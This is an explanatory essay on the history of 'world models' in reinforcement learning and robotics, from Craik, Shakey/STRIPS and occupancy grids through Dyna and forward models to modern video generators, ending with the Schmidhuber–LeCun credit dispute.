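# What "world model" meant in reinforcement learning and robotics, and how large video models changed it

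## Agents, environments and models: the background

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen next, and in particular how the outcome depends on the system's actions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards and penalties. Its researchers have worked with such predictors for decades because a robot that can predict that an action will break a plate may not have to break one to learn to avoid that action.

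Since about 2023, the term "world model" has also covered quite different systems. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) described a small neural network that helped a simulated racing car to steer. OpenAI's report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) presented Sora, which generates up to a minute of video from text, images or clips. OpenAI did not design it to control a vehicle. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that makes explorable 3D scenes, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. It counts a text-to-video system that produces a drone shot of a city as one kind of world model, even though the buildings would fall apart if someone tried to drive through the city.

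Whether the steering network and the film-maker share more than a name depends on a few ideas that are older than both.

### The loop

For a household robot that has to clear a table, an example from Zhang, Zeng and Zhang's *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), the agent is the program that decides what the robot does. The environment is everything outside that program that responds to its decisions, including the table, the dishes, the sink and even the robot's own arm. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as environment, however much the agent knows about it. Motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment even when they are inside the robot's body.

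At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of every dish and every joint of the arm. The agent picks an action, such as closing the gripper. One step later the environment is in a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that might be +1 for a dish in the sink and −5 for a broken one. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and the rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy.

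One function describes how the environment behaves:

p(s′, r | s, a)

The function gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the current state is s and the agent takes action a. If the robot closes its gripper on a wet mug, the function might assign 0.90 to "mug in the gripper, reward 0", 0.08 to "mug still on the table, reward 0" and 0.02 to "mug in pieces on the floor, reward −5". For each state and action, the probabilities add up to 1.

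The notation relies on the Markov property, the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the mug is already sliding, the state must include its speed, because position alone would not determine what happens next.

Some environments are small enough to write down completely. The textbook describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office and has only two states, high battery and low battery. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts on a low battery drains it with probability 1 − β, in which case the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. With waiting and recharging included, a table of ten rows describes the whole environment, but nobody can write such a table for a kitchen.

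### What the agent cannot see

The table-clearing robot receives observations, which are camera images and sensor readings, rather than the state itself. A bowl behind the cereal box is part of the state but doesn't appear in the image, and a single still image can't show whether the mug is moving. This kind of loop is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, and World Labs places the original technical meaning of "world model" in that tradition.

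An agent needs memory when it can observe only part of its environment's state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running machine with six joints. If its sensors report only how fast each joint turns, no single reading gives the angles of the joints. The agent can recover the angles by adding up past speeds, but only if those speeds have been stored.

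There are two common ways to keep the past. One is to maintain a belief, meaning a probability for every state the environment might be in. After an action a and a new observation o, the agent revises its belief b like this:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts where things are now from where they probably were and what the robot just did. The factor O(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states that would have produced what the camera recorded. An agent that works this way needs an estimate of p to work out its current state, even before it plans anything. In this sense, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats a world model as more than a predictor of pixels, since it must also cover the hidden state and how observations arise from it.

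The calculation is rarely feasible outside special cases, so reinforcement learning researchers more often skip it and summarise the history directly, as Vernade and colleagues explain. They feed the policy the last few frames, or they train a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation. A compact internal summary like this is called a latent state. In principle the agent loses nothing, since the full history holds the same information as the belief, but in practice a great deal depends on what the summary leaves out.

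### Environment, simulator, model

It is easy to confuse the environment, a simulator written by hand, and a model learned from data. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) offers a useful test by defining a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics. Once the mug is on the floor in the real kitchen, the robot has to carry on from there, but with a model it can return to the moment before the grasp and try a different one, as many times as it likes.

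A hand-written simulator is a program in which people have specified the shapes, masses and laws of motion. Whether it is part of the environment or a model depends on how the agent uses it. Researchers often train a policy in a simulator because it is safer and cheaper than a robot. The agent simply acts there, step after step, so the simulator is effectively part of the environment, as Vernade and colleagues point out. The same code serves as a model if the agent can rewind it to compare actions. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, used the exact rules of its games in this way, so it did not have to learn how the pieces move.

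A learned model comes from experience. In its simplest form, which Moerland and colleagues describe, it is a matter of counting:

T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, ·)

Here n(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s led to s′, and the sum runs over all the observed outcomes of that action in that state. If the robot has closed its gripper on wet mugs 200 times, and 180 mugs ended up in the gripper, 16 on the table and 4 on the floor, the estimates are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Counting soon becomes impractical, because the number of counts needed grows exponentially with the number of things the state describes. Neural networks replaced counting because they can generalise from the grasps in the data to similar grasps outside it.

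Engineers can write simulators by hand, but according to the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), physics engines struggle with deformable objects, fluids and granular material, such as dishcloths, soup and rice in a kitchen. A model learned from recordings can approximate these, but its errors can be harder to anticipate because nobody chose its simplifications. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), another survey, accepts that practice inside a learned simulator saves time on real robots, but only if the simulator preserves the causal effects of the robot's actions. This condition is demanding, and a model can look convincing without meeting it.

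Even roboticists do not all use "world model" the same way. Zhang and colleagues also count physics-based simulators as world models. The older use in reinforcement learning is narrower and centres on learned dynamics models, which are trained on experience to predict the next state and often the reward.

### Learning with a model and without one

A model does not choose anything. To get behaviour out of it, something has to compare actions, and the comparison rests on an equation that both branches of reinforcement learning use:

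Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

Q is the value of taking action a in state s. It is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the immediate reward r plus γ times V, the total reward the agent can expect from the next state onward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent has an estimate of p, so it can calculate the right-hand side for each candidate action without moving the arm. It can also chain predictions into a rollout, feeding each predicted state back in as the input for the next. The agent can use rollouts to plan its next move or to train its policy. Dyna, which Sutton published at the start of the 1990s, used a learned model to train its policy this way.

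Model-free methods adjust Q, or the policy itself, directly from experience, without estimating p. This avoids the work of building a model and the errors that come with one, but it can take a lot of experience. In Vernade and colleagues' experiment, a model-free learner took about 200,000 steps to make Half-Cheetah run. That many steps is easy to run in simulation, but on a physical robot it means wear, breakages and having someone standing by.

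The line between model-free and model-based methods is not sharp. Many model-free programs store past transitions in a "replay buffer" and learn from them repeatedly, and Vernade's and Moerland's groups both remark that this buffer can be seen as a crude model of the environment. Moerland and colleagues also define model-based reinforcement learning more narrowly than most. They classify a system that learns a model but plans afresh each time, without storing a general policy or value function, as planning rather than model-based reinforcement learning.

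### Craik's small-scale model

Histories of world models usually begin with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought works by running a model of events. An engineer can work out in the mind whether a bridge will bear a train, instead of building several to see which collapse. Likewise, an organism that carries a "small-scale model" in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise.

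Craik described a model "of external reality and of its own possible actions", and the inclusion of actions matters for the later dispute over the term. It makes his description close to p(s′, r | s, a) without the reward. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the words about actions, which makes Craik sound like a forerunner of any system that represents the world.

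Craik stated that a model "need not resemble the real object pictorially". His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the way the tides do, and so gives the water level at any hour. He also expected every model to fail somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

All this was a hypothesis, and Craik called the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology scanty. The chapter that sets out the idea does not use the phrase "world model", which later writers connected to it.

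### How a video generator learns

A video generator starts with pictures instead. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows the process clearly because it describes a generator trained from scratch on footage from car cameras.

Raw video is too bulky to work with, so a separate network compresses it first. One training clip has 25 frames of 320 by 416 pixels with three colour values each, about 10 million numbers. The compressed version has about 233,000. The researchers then spoil it with random noise:

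xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

Here x₁ is the compressed clip, x₀ is pure noise, and t sets the mixture, from all noise at 0 to the clean clip at 1. The generator receives the mixture, the value of t and a hint, in this case the first frame. It predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction over millions of examples. To make a new video, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps, then a decoder turns the result into pixels.

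Researchers call these systems diffusion models. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially the same method at Adobe, with a written caption as the hint. Sora learned to predict the clean version of small noisy blocks of video. Other generators use no noise. They turn the video into a sequence of codes, hide some of the codes or cut the sequence short, and learn to fill in the gaps or continue the sequence.

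The basic training objective for a video model does not include rewards, and it includes actions only if someone supplies them as part of the conditioning input. It requires video, which is abundant on the internet, whereas recordings of robots with their motor commands are scarce.

That abundance matters because of scaling, the tendency of these networks to improve in a regular way as their builders enlarge the network, the amount of training and the computing power behind both. Besnier and colleagues trained models of eleven sizes on the same number of clips. The error on unseen footage fell from 0.1528 for a network of 1.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to 0.0828 for one of 1.1 billion. A simple curve fits the results, with N in millions of parameters:

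L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041 × N^(−0.2125)

Each further gain takes more resources than the last, but the gains are predictable. The team used a similar curve for computing power to forecast an error of 0.0753 for a network of 9 billion parameters before training it. The actual error was 0.0781. Ge and colleagues fitted laws of this kind to work out how to divide computing power between network size and training data. With ten times the computing power, their video results suggest making the network about three and a half times as large and using the rest for more training data.

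A forecast that good makes it easier to justify a very large training run. But it forecasts how well the network restores noisy video, and an agent needs to know what its own actions will do. To test something closer to that, Besnier and colleagues trained their models further with the car's path as an extra input, then measured how far the path in the generated 2.5-second clip strayed from the one the real car took. For the largest model, the average gap was 3.84 metres with the path as input and 4.02 metres without it. Some of the gap is measurement error, since another program had to estimate the paths from the video, but giving the model the path made very little difference to where the car went.

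## The world model as a list of facts: planning robots from 1969 to the 1980s

Robots had world models long before anyone trained neural networks as world models. Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute in California, with money from the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, built and programmed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and whisker-like touch sensors. Shakey drove through a few rooms and pushed boxes around. The computer that controlled it was far too big to fit on the robot and sent commands by radio.

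To plan, the computer needed a record of where things were and a description of what each action would do. The Shakey team at first counted both as modelling. Nilsson (1969), in *A Mobile Automaton*, called "a body of knowledge about the effects of actions" a type of model of the world. That is close to Craik's idea and to a learned dynamics model, except that people supplied the knowledge. Within two years, the group no longer included the effects of actions in what it called the world model.

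### Facts inside, effects outside

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planning program for Shakey that searches a space of "world models" for one in which a given goal is true. Each world model is a set of statements in formal logic about one situation. In a small example, the world model consists of ATR(a), AT(B, b) and AT(C, c), which mean that the robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c.

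The program also has operators, which describe what the robot can do. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, a delete list of statements that the action makes untrue, and an add list of statements that it makes true. The example needs two:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(x, y): go from x to y | ATR(x) | ATR(x) | ATR(y) |
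| push(u, x, y): push object u from x to y | AT(u, x), ATR(x) | AT(u, x), ATR(x) | AT(u, y), ATR(y) |

Suppose the goal is to have B at c. Pushing B would achieve it, but the robot has to be at b first, so the plan starts with a walk:

| Step | World model afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | ATR(a), AT(B, b), AT(C, c) |
| goto(a, b) | ATR(b), AT(B, b), AT(C, c) |
| push(B, b, c) | ATR(c), AT(B, c), AT(C, c) |

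The statement about C stays in the model after both steps because neither delete list mentions it. The main novelty of STRIPS was this convention that whatever an operator doesn't name stays as it was. The 1969 system had needed an extra axiom to establish that an object stays put when the robot pushes a different one, and its theorem prover might have to prove this again after every action. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

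The last line of the table has boxes B and C in the same place, b. Nilsson and Fikes included a rule that an object cannot be in two places at once, but no rule against two objects sharing a place, and their sample plan pushes C to b while B is still there. Perhaps b is a patch of floor with room for both. The program has no way to distinguish that case from a collision, because nobody wrote down what happens when one box hits another.

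In the notation of reinforcement learning, the STRIPS world model is the state s. The operators correspond to the transition function p(s′ | s, a), with every outcome certain, but they are not part of the world model. People wrote both the operators and the starting facts of the example.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson kept this division in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). They wrote that the program must have "a model of each action" but reserved "world model" for the facts. In a footnote, they described their use of "model" as customary in artificial intelligence and warned readers not to confuse it with the logicians' term.

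Their paper also shows how the program finds a plan without trying every action. In its example, the robot is in room R1, the box is in R2 and the goal is to have a box in R1. A theorem prover first checks whether the goal already follows from the facts. When the proof fails, the program looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds "push a box through a door". The robot must be in the same room as the box to do this, so getting there becomes a new goal, which "go through a door" can achieve. The program therefore has a plan of two actions before the robot moves.

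The facts were harder to maintain on the real robot. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of reports, has a section headed "The Robot's World Model", which describes a database of statements about doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot. Experimenters could type in facts at a teletype, and Shakey's own programs also changed entries, for example by updating the robot's position after a move. But a move could also make other statements false, such as one that the robot was next to a certain box. The team therefore made the movement programs responsible only for a basic set of facts, and attached to every other statement the basic facts it depended on. When a program fetched one of these other statements, the system deleted it if any fact it depended on was no longer in the database.

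### A map made from echoes

Shakey's first system kept a second world model alongside the list of facts, a map that divided the floor into square cells marked empty, full, partly full or unknown. The second system dropped the map as a separate model but still kept a grid of explored and unexplored floor for each room. In the 1980s, maps of this kind became world models on their own, and robots filled them in from sensor data.

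*High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (Moravec and Elfes, 1984) describes a ring of 24 sonar sensors mounted on Neptune, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University. The sensors were cheap and measured distance to within about 1%, but each beam was 30 degrees wide. An echo from ten feet away means that something lies on an arc about five feet long, and that the space in front of the arc is probably clear. To use such vague evidence, the researchers mapped locations instead of listing objects. For each cell of a grid, they collected evidence about whether anything was in it (Carnegie Mellon University, *Occupancy Grids in 1984*).

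Every cell starts with two scores of zero, one for "empty" and one for "occupied". When reading k suggests that a cell is clear, the program raises the first score:

Emp := Emp + Empₖ − Emp × Empₖ

If two readings support "empty" for a cell with 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.8. A third beam, from a different angle, might then return an echo whose arc crosses this cell and one neighbour, with each given a 0.5 share as the possible source. The program multiplies each share by 1 − Emp. The first cell's share falls to 0.1, while the neighbour, which has no other evidence, keeps 0.5. Rescaled to add up to 1, the shares are 0.17 and 0.83. The map marks the first cell empty because it has more evidence for "empty" than for "occupied", and marks the neighbour as a probable obstacle, which no single beam could have located.

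A few hundred readings were enough to map a thousand square feet and place objects to within a foot. Neptune used such maps to drive the length of a cluttered laboratory. *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation* (Elfes, 1989) replaced the two scores with one probability per cell, which starts at 0.5 and is updated by Bayes' rule. A reading that is three times as likely when the cell is occupied as when it is empty raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second such reading raises it to 0.9.

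Elfes called the result a "stochastic spatial world model" and contrasted it with the geometric world models common in robotics at the time. Those described a room as lines and surfaces, and Elfes considered them sparse and brittle. The grid worked well in unprepared places, including a wooded park, but it can predict very little. It does only half of the belief update, weighing new observations for each cell separately, and has no rule for how a cell's contents change. In the 1984 version, the score for "empty" can never fall, which suits a room where nothing moves.

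A robot can still plan a route with such a map by treating cells that are probably occupied as risky. The facts now came from sensors instead of people, but engineers still wrote the dynamics, such as the rule that turning the wheels moves the robot forward.

### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that most of this effort was misplaced. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model. He reasoned that stored descriptions leave things out and become outdated as soon as something moves, whereas the world is complete and always up to date, so a robot that senses the right things often enough can do without the description. Brooks also argued that much of intelligence consists of reducing a messy room to a few relevant facts, and that researchers had been doing that part themselves,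 leaving their programs only the search. As evidence, he offered robots built in layers, each of which connected sensors fairly directly to motors. These robots wandered about and avoided obstacles without any central model. Brooks concluded that explicit models get in the way of behaviour at that level.

The Shakey project's records support much of this. The reports in Nilsson's collection describe a "real, but contrived" environment. The team painted the objects red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and put a dark strip along the foot of the walls so that the camera could find the edge. According to Nilsson, the first version of the robot used vision only at the start of a journey and after it bumped into something unexpected.

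But Nilsson accepted in his 1969 paper that the model would lack details, and he gave the robot sensors partly so that it could check predictions against reality as it carried out a plan. If a model is stale, the remedy may be to look more often and correct it.

A robot can't sense objects that are out of view, however long it looks. In Fikes and colleagues' example, the robot is in R1 and the box is in the next room. The robot could wander until it found a box, but to go straight to the right door, it must have stored something about the room behind it.

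A different difficulty arises when an action helps only later. The same paper gives the example of a hypothetical robot that closes a high window by pushing a box under it and climbing up. Pushing the box has no effect on the window, so nothing the robot senses at that moment shows that the push was useful. A layered robot of the kind Brooks proposed might have a ready-made routine for windows, but somebody would have to build the routine, or the robot would have to find it by trial and error.

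For reinforcement learning, the most important reason to have a model is that even a poor one lets a robot compare actions before performing them. Without a model, a robot learning by trial and error finds out what an action does only after performing it.

Despite these replies, Brooks's case remains strong for steering around furniture, where the robot can sense everything relevant. Fetching and arranging things requires some memory and prediction, but far less than a full description of the building. None of the replies addresses the complaint that people were choosing the abstractions. Having the machine learn its own model was a better answer to that complaint, and a few researchers had already begun to try it.

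### The word, the idea and the learned network

The term "world model" was in use in machine learning by 1985, when Sutton and Pinette published *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*. ("Connectionist" was the usual word for neural networks at the time.) Reference works often date the term's arrival in the field to 1990 and credit Jürgen Schmidhuber, later the co-author of *World Models*. Sutton and Pinette cited Craik and remarked that internal models were already commonplace in artificial intelligence. They thought networks could add learning, since the usual search methods assumed a model that was complete and known.

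The network learned the layout of a simulated maze. Each unit stood for one place, and training adjusted the strength of each connection to match the probability that one place follows another, scaled down by a discount factor. When activity spread from the unit for the current place, it settled into a pattern that predicted how often the agent would visit each of the other places in the near future.

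To test whether such a model was useful, Sutton and Pinette let a program explore a larger maze for 100 circuits without reward, then placed a reward at one spot. A wrong turn still led to the reward, only more slowly, so a learner without a model could easily settle for a poor route. In all ten runs, the program with the model found the best route, or nearly the best, within three circuits. The program without a model was still erratic and far from the best route after 100 circuits, even though it was the only one whose settings the researchers had tuned for this maze.

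The network lacked an important part of a world model in the older sense, because it took no account of the agent's choice. It predicted the next place from the current one, so it could forecast what tends to come after a junction but not what would come after turning left there. Sutton and Pinette stated this limit. A separate part of the program chose the turns and learned from whether the forecast of reward improved after each one.

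The idea of a world model is older than the term. Craik had the idea in 1943, and the Shakey team was using a hand-written version by 1969. Networks that learned a model also existed before 1990, and probably before 1985. Sutton and Pinette cite a 1981 article by Sutton and Andrew Barto about an adaptive network that "constructs and uses an internal model of its world".

Several groups were using the phrase "world model" in 1990. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) built one by gradient descent in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, and Sutton applied the phrase to the model that Dyna learns. Schmidhuber (1991) also treated the term as already in use, writing in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that modules which learn to predict an agent's inputs "often are called" adaptive world models. His examples include designs by Paul Werbos and Michael Jordan, in which the network receives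 the controller's latest output and the current observation.

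## The world model as a learned predictor of what actions do

The networks of Werbos and Jordan had an input that Sutton and Pinette's maze network lacked, the agent's own action. Given that input, a program can present the same situation to the network twice, with two different actions, and compare the forecasts. From about 1990, a learned dynamics model of this kind became the standard sense of "world model" in reinforcement learning:

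(s, a) → (s′, r)

Where the outcome is uncertain, the output is an estimate of p(s′, r | s, a).

This nearly reverses the usage in STRIPS, where "world model" meant only the list of facts. In the newer sense, the world model takes the facts as input and predicts how actions change them.

### System identification

Control engineers had fitted predictors like this for decades under the name of system identification. They record what they do to a machine and how it responds, then look for an equation that reproduces the record. Suppose that x is how many degrees warmer a room is than the air outside, and u is the power of its heater, from 0 for off to 1 for full. A simple candidate for the temperature difference ten minutes later is

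x′ = a x + b u

If the room cools from 10 degrees to 9 with the heater off, a is 0.9. If it warms from 10 to 11 with the heater on full, b is 2, because 0.9 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 11. An engineer can then calculate, without running the heater again, that holding the room at 15 degrees takes three-quarters power, because 0.9 × 15 + 2 × 0.75 = 15. Real measurements are noisy, so engineers take many of them and choose the values of a and b that fit best, but the result is still a learned dynamics model with two adjustable numbers.

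Optimal control, which took shape in the late 1950s and the 1960s, starts from such a model and calculates the best sequence of actions. *The Eighty-Year Argument*, DeSegur's essay on who deserves credit for world models, calls Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho's *Applied Optimal Control* (1969) the standard reference. One of its methods was to improve a whole sequence of actions in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the predicted cost.

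In the heater example, an engineer has to guess the form of the equation before fitting it. Guessing the form is easy for a heater but hard for a truck with a trailer. Neural networks removed most of the guessing because a large enough network can approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and outputs.

### Dyna: practice inside the model

Learning researchers took dynamic programming, among other methods, from control theory. It calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and it needs a complete model of the task. Werbos argued in 1987 for AI systems that approximate dynamic programming. Sutton credited him with the general idea in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* before describing Dyna. Sutton's 1990 paper defines its "world model" as a component "intended to mimic the one-step input-output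 behavior of the real world".

Dyna applies one learning rule to two kinds of experience, real transitions from the world and simulated ones from the model. The version called Dyna-Q keeps a table of values, Q(x, a), for taking action a in state x, and a model that stores what each action led to. It repeats these lines:

1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or simulated.
2. Pick a state x. If the experience is real, x is the state the agent is in. If it is simulated, x can be any state.
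3. Choose an action a. In the real world, take the action with the highest Q. In simulation, pick one at random.
4. Get the next state y and the reward r, from the world if the experience is real and from the model if it is simulated.
5. If the experience is real, update the model with x, a, y and r.
6. Update the value: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a) ].
7. Go back to line 1.

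In line 6, max Q(y, ·) is the value of the best action in the next state. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the old value and the one calculated from the new experience, and the learning rate β sets how much of that difference is added to the old value. Without the simulated experiences, the model has no effect and the program is plain Q-learning, a model-free method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989.

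A two-step corridor shows what the simulation adds. The agent starts at A, steps forward to B, then steps to the exit and receives a reward of 1. All values start at 0, the discount γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1.

| Experience | New value | Q at A | Q at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real step from A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real step from B to the exit | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulated step from A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

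One real pass leaves the value of A at 0, because the agent knew nothing about B when it left A. A single simulated step then raises it to 0.9. Without a model, the agent would have to walk the corridor again to learn the same thing. In a corridor of ten steps, a model-free learner of this kind needs ten walks before the value of the first state rises above 0. With a model, one walk and nine simulated steps would be enough if the program happened to take the steps in order from the exit backwards. Dyna picked states without following that order, so it needed more simulated steps, but computing time was easier to come by than real steps.

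Sutton measured the benefit in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, some of them blocked. The agent could move in four directions and received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Each time it reached the goal, it went straight back to the start. These runs used a variant, Dyna-AHC, which stores the policy separately from the values of states but mixes real and simulated experience in the same way. Sutton compared 0, 10 and 100 simulated steps for each real one and averaged 100 runs of each.

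With no simulated steps, the agent's trips got much shorter, but slowly, because each trip extended the useful part of the policy by only one square. With 10 simulated steps, the trips shortened far sooner, and with 100, the agent was generally following the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent with 100 simulated steps had preferred directions over much of the maze, while the agent with none had one only in the square next to the goal.

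Brooks's complaint that stored descriptions go out of date also applies to learned models, and Sutton tested this. In one experiment, he let the agents learn a short path for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. Dyna-AHC received almost no reward after the change. Dyna-Q reliably found the longer path, but only after about 800 steps.

The opposite change was harder to handle. When Sutton opened a shortcut and left the old path intact, ordinary Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model still contained the wall, and the old path still led to reward, so nothing prompted the agent to test the wall again. Sutton added a bonus for actions that the agent had not tried for a long time. The update replaces the reward r with r + ε√n, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in the real environment and ε is a small constant. Because the bonus also applies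 in simulated experience, its effect spreads back from a distant square to the squares around the agent, which then plans a route there. Only the version with the bonus found the shortcut, though it earned reward slightly more slowly before the maze changed.

The mazes were tiny, and Sutton noted that they were easy because tables could hold every state and action and the agent always knew where it was. A learner with a camera has neither advantage. But the experiments showed that an incomplete and sometimes wrong model could speed up learning.

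### Sending gradients through the model

Dyna uses only the model's outputs, as practice. Other researchers used the fact that a neural network is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how much its output would change if an input changed slightly. When the network is a model and the input is an action, this calculation shows how to improve the action.

Suppose that the room from the heater example is 10 degrees warmer than outside, the target is 11, and the controller has chosen half power. The model predicts 0.9 × 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 10, one degree short, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to the power is

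2 × (10 − 11) × 2 = −4

The minus sign means that more power would reduce the error. Raising the power by a tenth of the slope's size, from 0.5 to 0.9, raises the prediction to 10.8 and cuts the squared error to 0.04. The final factor of 2 in the slope is b, the model's estimate of the heater's effect. A learner without that estimate could measure that the room was too cold but would have to find by trial which way to turn the knob.

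If the controller is also a neural network, the same calculation continues into its weights. In work published in 1989 and 1990, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow did this at Stanford with a simulated trailer truck that had to reverse up to a loading dock. They trained one network, which they called an emulator, to predict the truck's next position from its current position and the steering. A second network, the controller, then steered the truck backwards until it stopped. The final distance from the dock was the error, and the program sent it back through the emulator and the controller alternately, one step of the manoeuvre at a time. Training could therefore correct early steering mistakes that contributed to the trailer ending up crooked much later.

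Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart generalised the method in 1992 and called the predictor a forward model. They were addressing the problem that a teacher can often specify the outcome but not the action. A child learning to speak, for instance, hears the right sound but is not told which muscle commands produce it.

Jordan and Rumelhart explained that training a network in the other direction, from the desired outcome to the action, can fail when several actions produce the same outcome. For example, a robot arm with two 1-metre links can place its hand 1 metre along and 1 metre up in two ways. It can lay the first link flat and bend the elbow up by 90 degrees, or raise the first link upright and bend the elbow the other way by 90 degrees. A network trained on both solutions tends to average them, giving a first link at 45 degrees and a straight elbow, which puts the hand 1.41 metres along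 and 1.41 metres up. A forward model avoids this problem because each pair of joint angles leads to one position. The gradient through it pushes the controller towards whichever working solution is nearer.

Nguyen and Widrow's system needed no memory because the truck's state was always visible. In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* addressed the harder case in which the current input is not enough to choose a good action. It used two recurrent networks, a controller and a model, so both could carry information forward from earlier steps. Some of the controller's inputs were "pain" and "pleasure" units, which reported punishment and reward.

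At each time step the controller chooses an action from its inputs and its memory, and the environment responds. The model, which receives the controller's latest input and output, predicts the new input before it arrives. The program then adjusts the model to reduce

Σ (actual input − predicted input)²

and adjusts the controller to reduce

Σ (desired pain or pleasure − actual pain or pleasure)²

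The desired level of pain is zero. Nobody can calculate the real environment's derivatives, so the program uses the model's derivatives to find out how the controller's weights affect pain. Schmidhuber pointed out that the model has to predict all the inputs, because an action may first change what the agent senses and only later cause pain. A model that predicted only pain could not link the two.

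The two networks could learn one after the other or at the same time. Learning at the same time concentrates the model's training on situations the controller meets, but Schmidhuber described several ways it could go wrong. An inaccurate model may mislead the controller. New experience may overwrite what the model had learned about old situations. Or the controller may keep repeating one action, so that the model never gets data about the alternatives. This last failure is similar to the one in Sutton's shortcut maze. To counter it, Schmidhuber proposed varying the actions randomly and adding a reward, which he called adaptive curiosity, wherever the model's predictions turned out wrong.

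Schmidhuber cited a remark by Jordan that the controller can improve even with an imperfect model. In the heater example, if the engineer had estimated b as 1 instead of 2, the slope would have the wrong size but the right sign, so the controller would still turn the heater up. If the estimate had the wrong sign, the controller would turn the heater down.

The experiments were modest. Two of Schmidhuber's students, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, trained a controller to act as a simple switch with memory, and 20 of 30 runs found an acceptable solution in under a million time steps. They also had the system balance a pole on a simulated cart without giving it any velocities. In some trials, balancing time rose from about 25 steps to more than 1,000 within a few hundred attempts, though the pole never stayed up indefinitely. The best balancing results used a "perfect model", the hand-written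 equations of the cart and pole, so they are better evidence for sending gradients through a model than for learning one.

Thrun, Möller and Linden chained copies of their learned model, one for each future step, and used gradients to adjust the planned actions until the predicted reward stopped rising. Optimal control had used a similar method with hand-written equations.

### Who said "world model", and who gets the credit

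The researchers who built these predictors did not agree on a name:

| Researchers | Name for the predictor | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Widrow | emulator | training a controller by gradients |
| Jordan and Rumelhart | forward model | training a controller by gradients |
| Sutton | world model | simulated practice |
| Schmidhuber | model network, environmental model | training a controller by gradients |
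| Thrun, Möller and Linden | adaptive world model | improving a plan by gradients |

Schmidhuber's entry covers the conference paper described above. He says he also used the term "world model" in a 1990 technical report called *Making the World Differentiable*.

That report is at the centre of a long public argument between Schmidhuber and Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when it began. In 2022 LeCun posted a position paper on OpenReview, a website where researchers comment on each other's work, proposing a machine built around a learned world model. Schmidhuber replied that the paper "rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015". LeCun told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that Schmidhuber "always" adds comments and that the position paper did cite one of Schmidhuber's papers.

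LeCun replied on OpenReview, in a comment that DeSegur quotes, that neither man had invented the concept. He traced differentiable world models to optimal control and trainable ones to system identification. He listed neural versions by Jordan, Widrow, Robinson and Fallside, Narendra and Werbos, "all predating your own work". The dispute resumed in spring 2026, when LeCun presented the slides *World Models* (2026) in a lecture at Brown University and was accused of leaving out Schmidhuber. "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen," he wrote on LinkedIn. He added that ideas are easy to come up with and that what matters is showing how to make them work.

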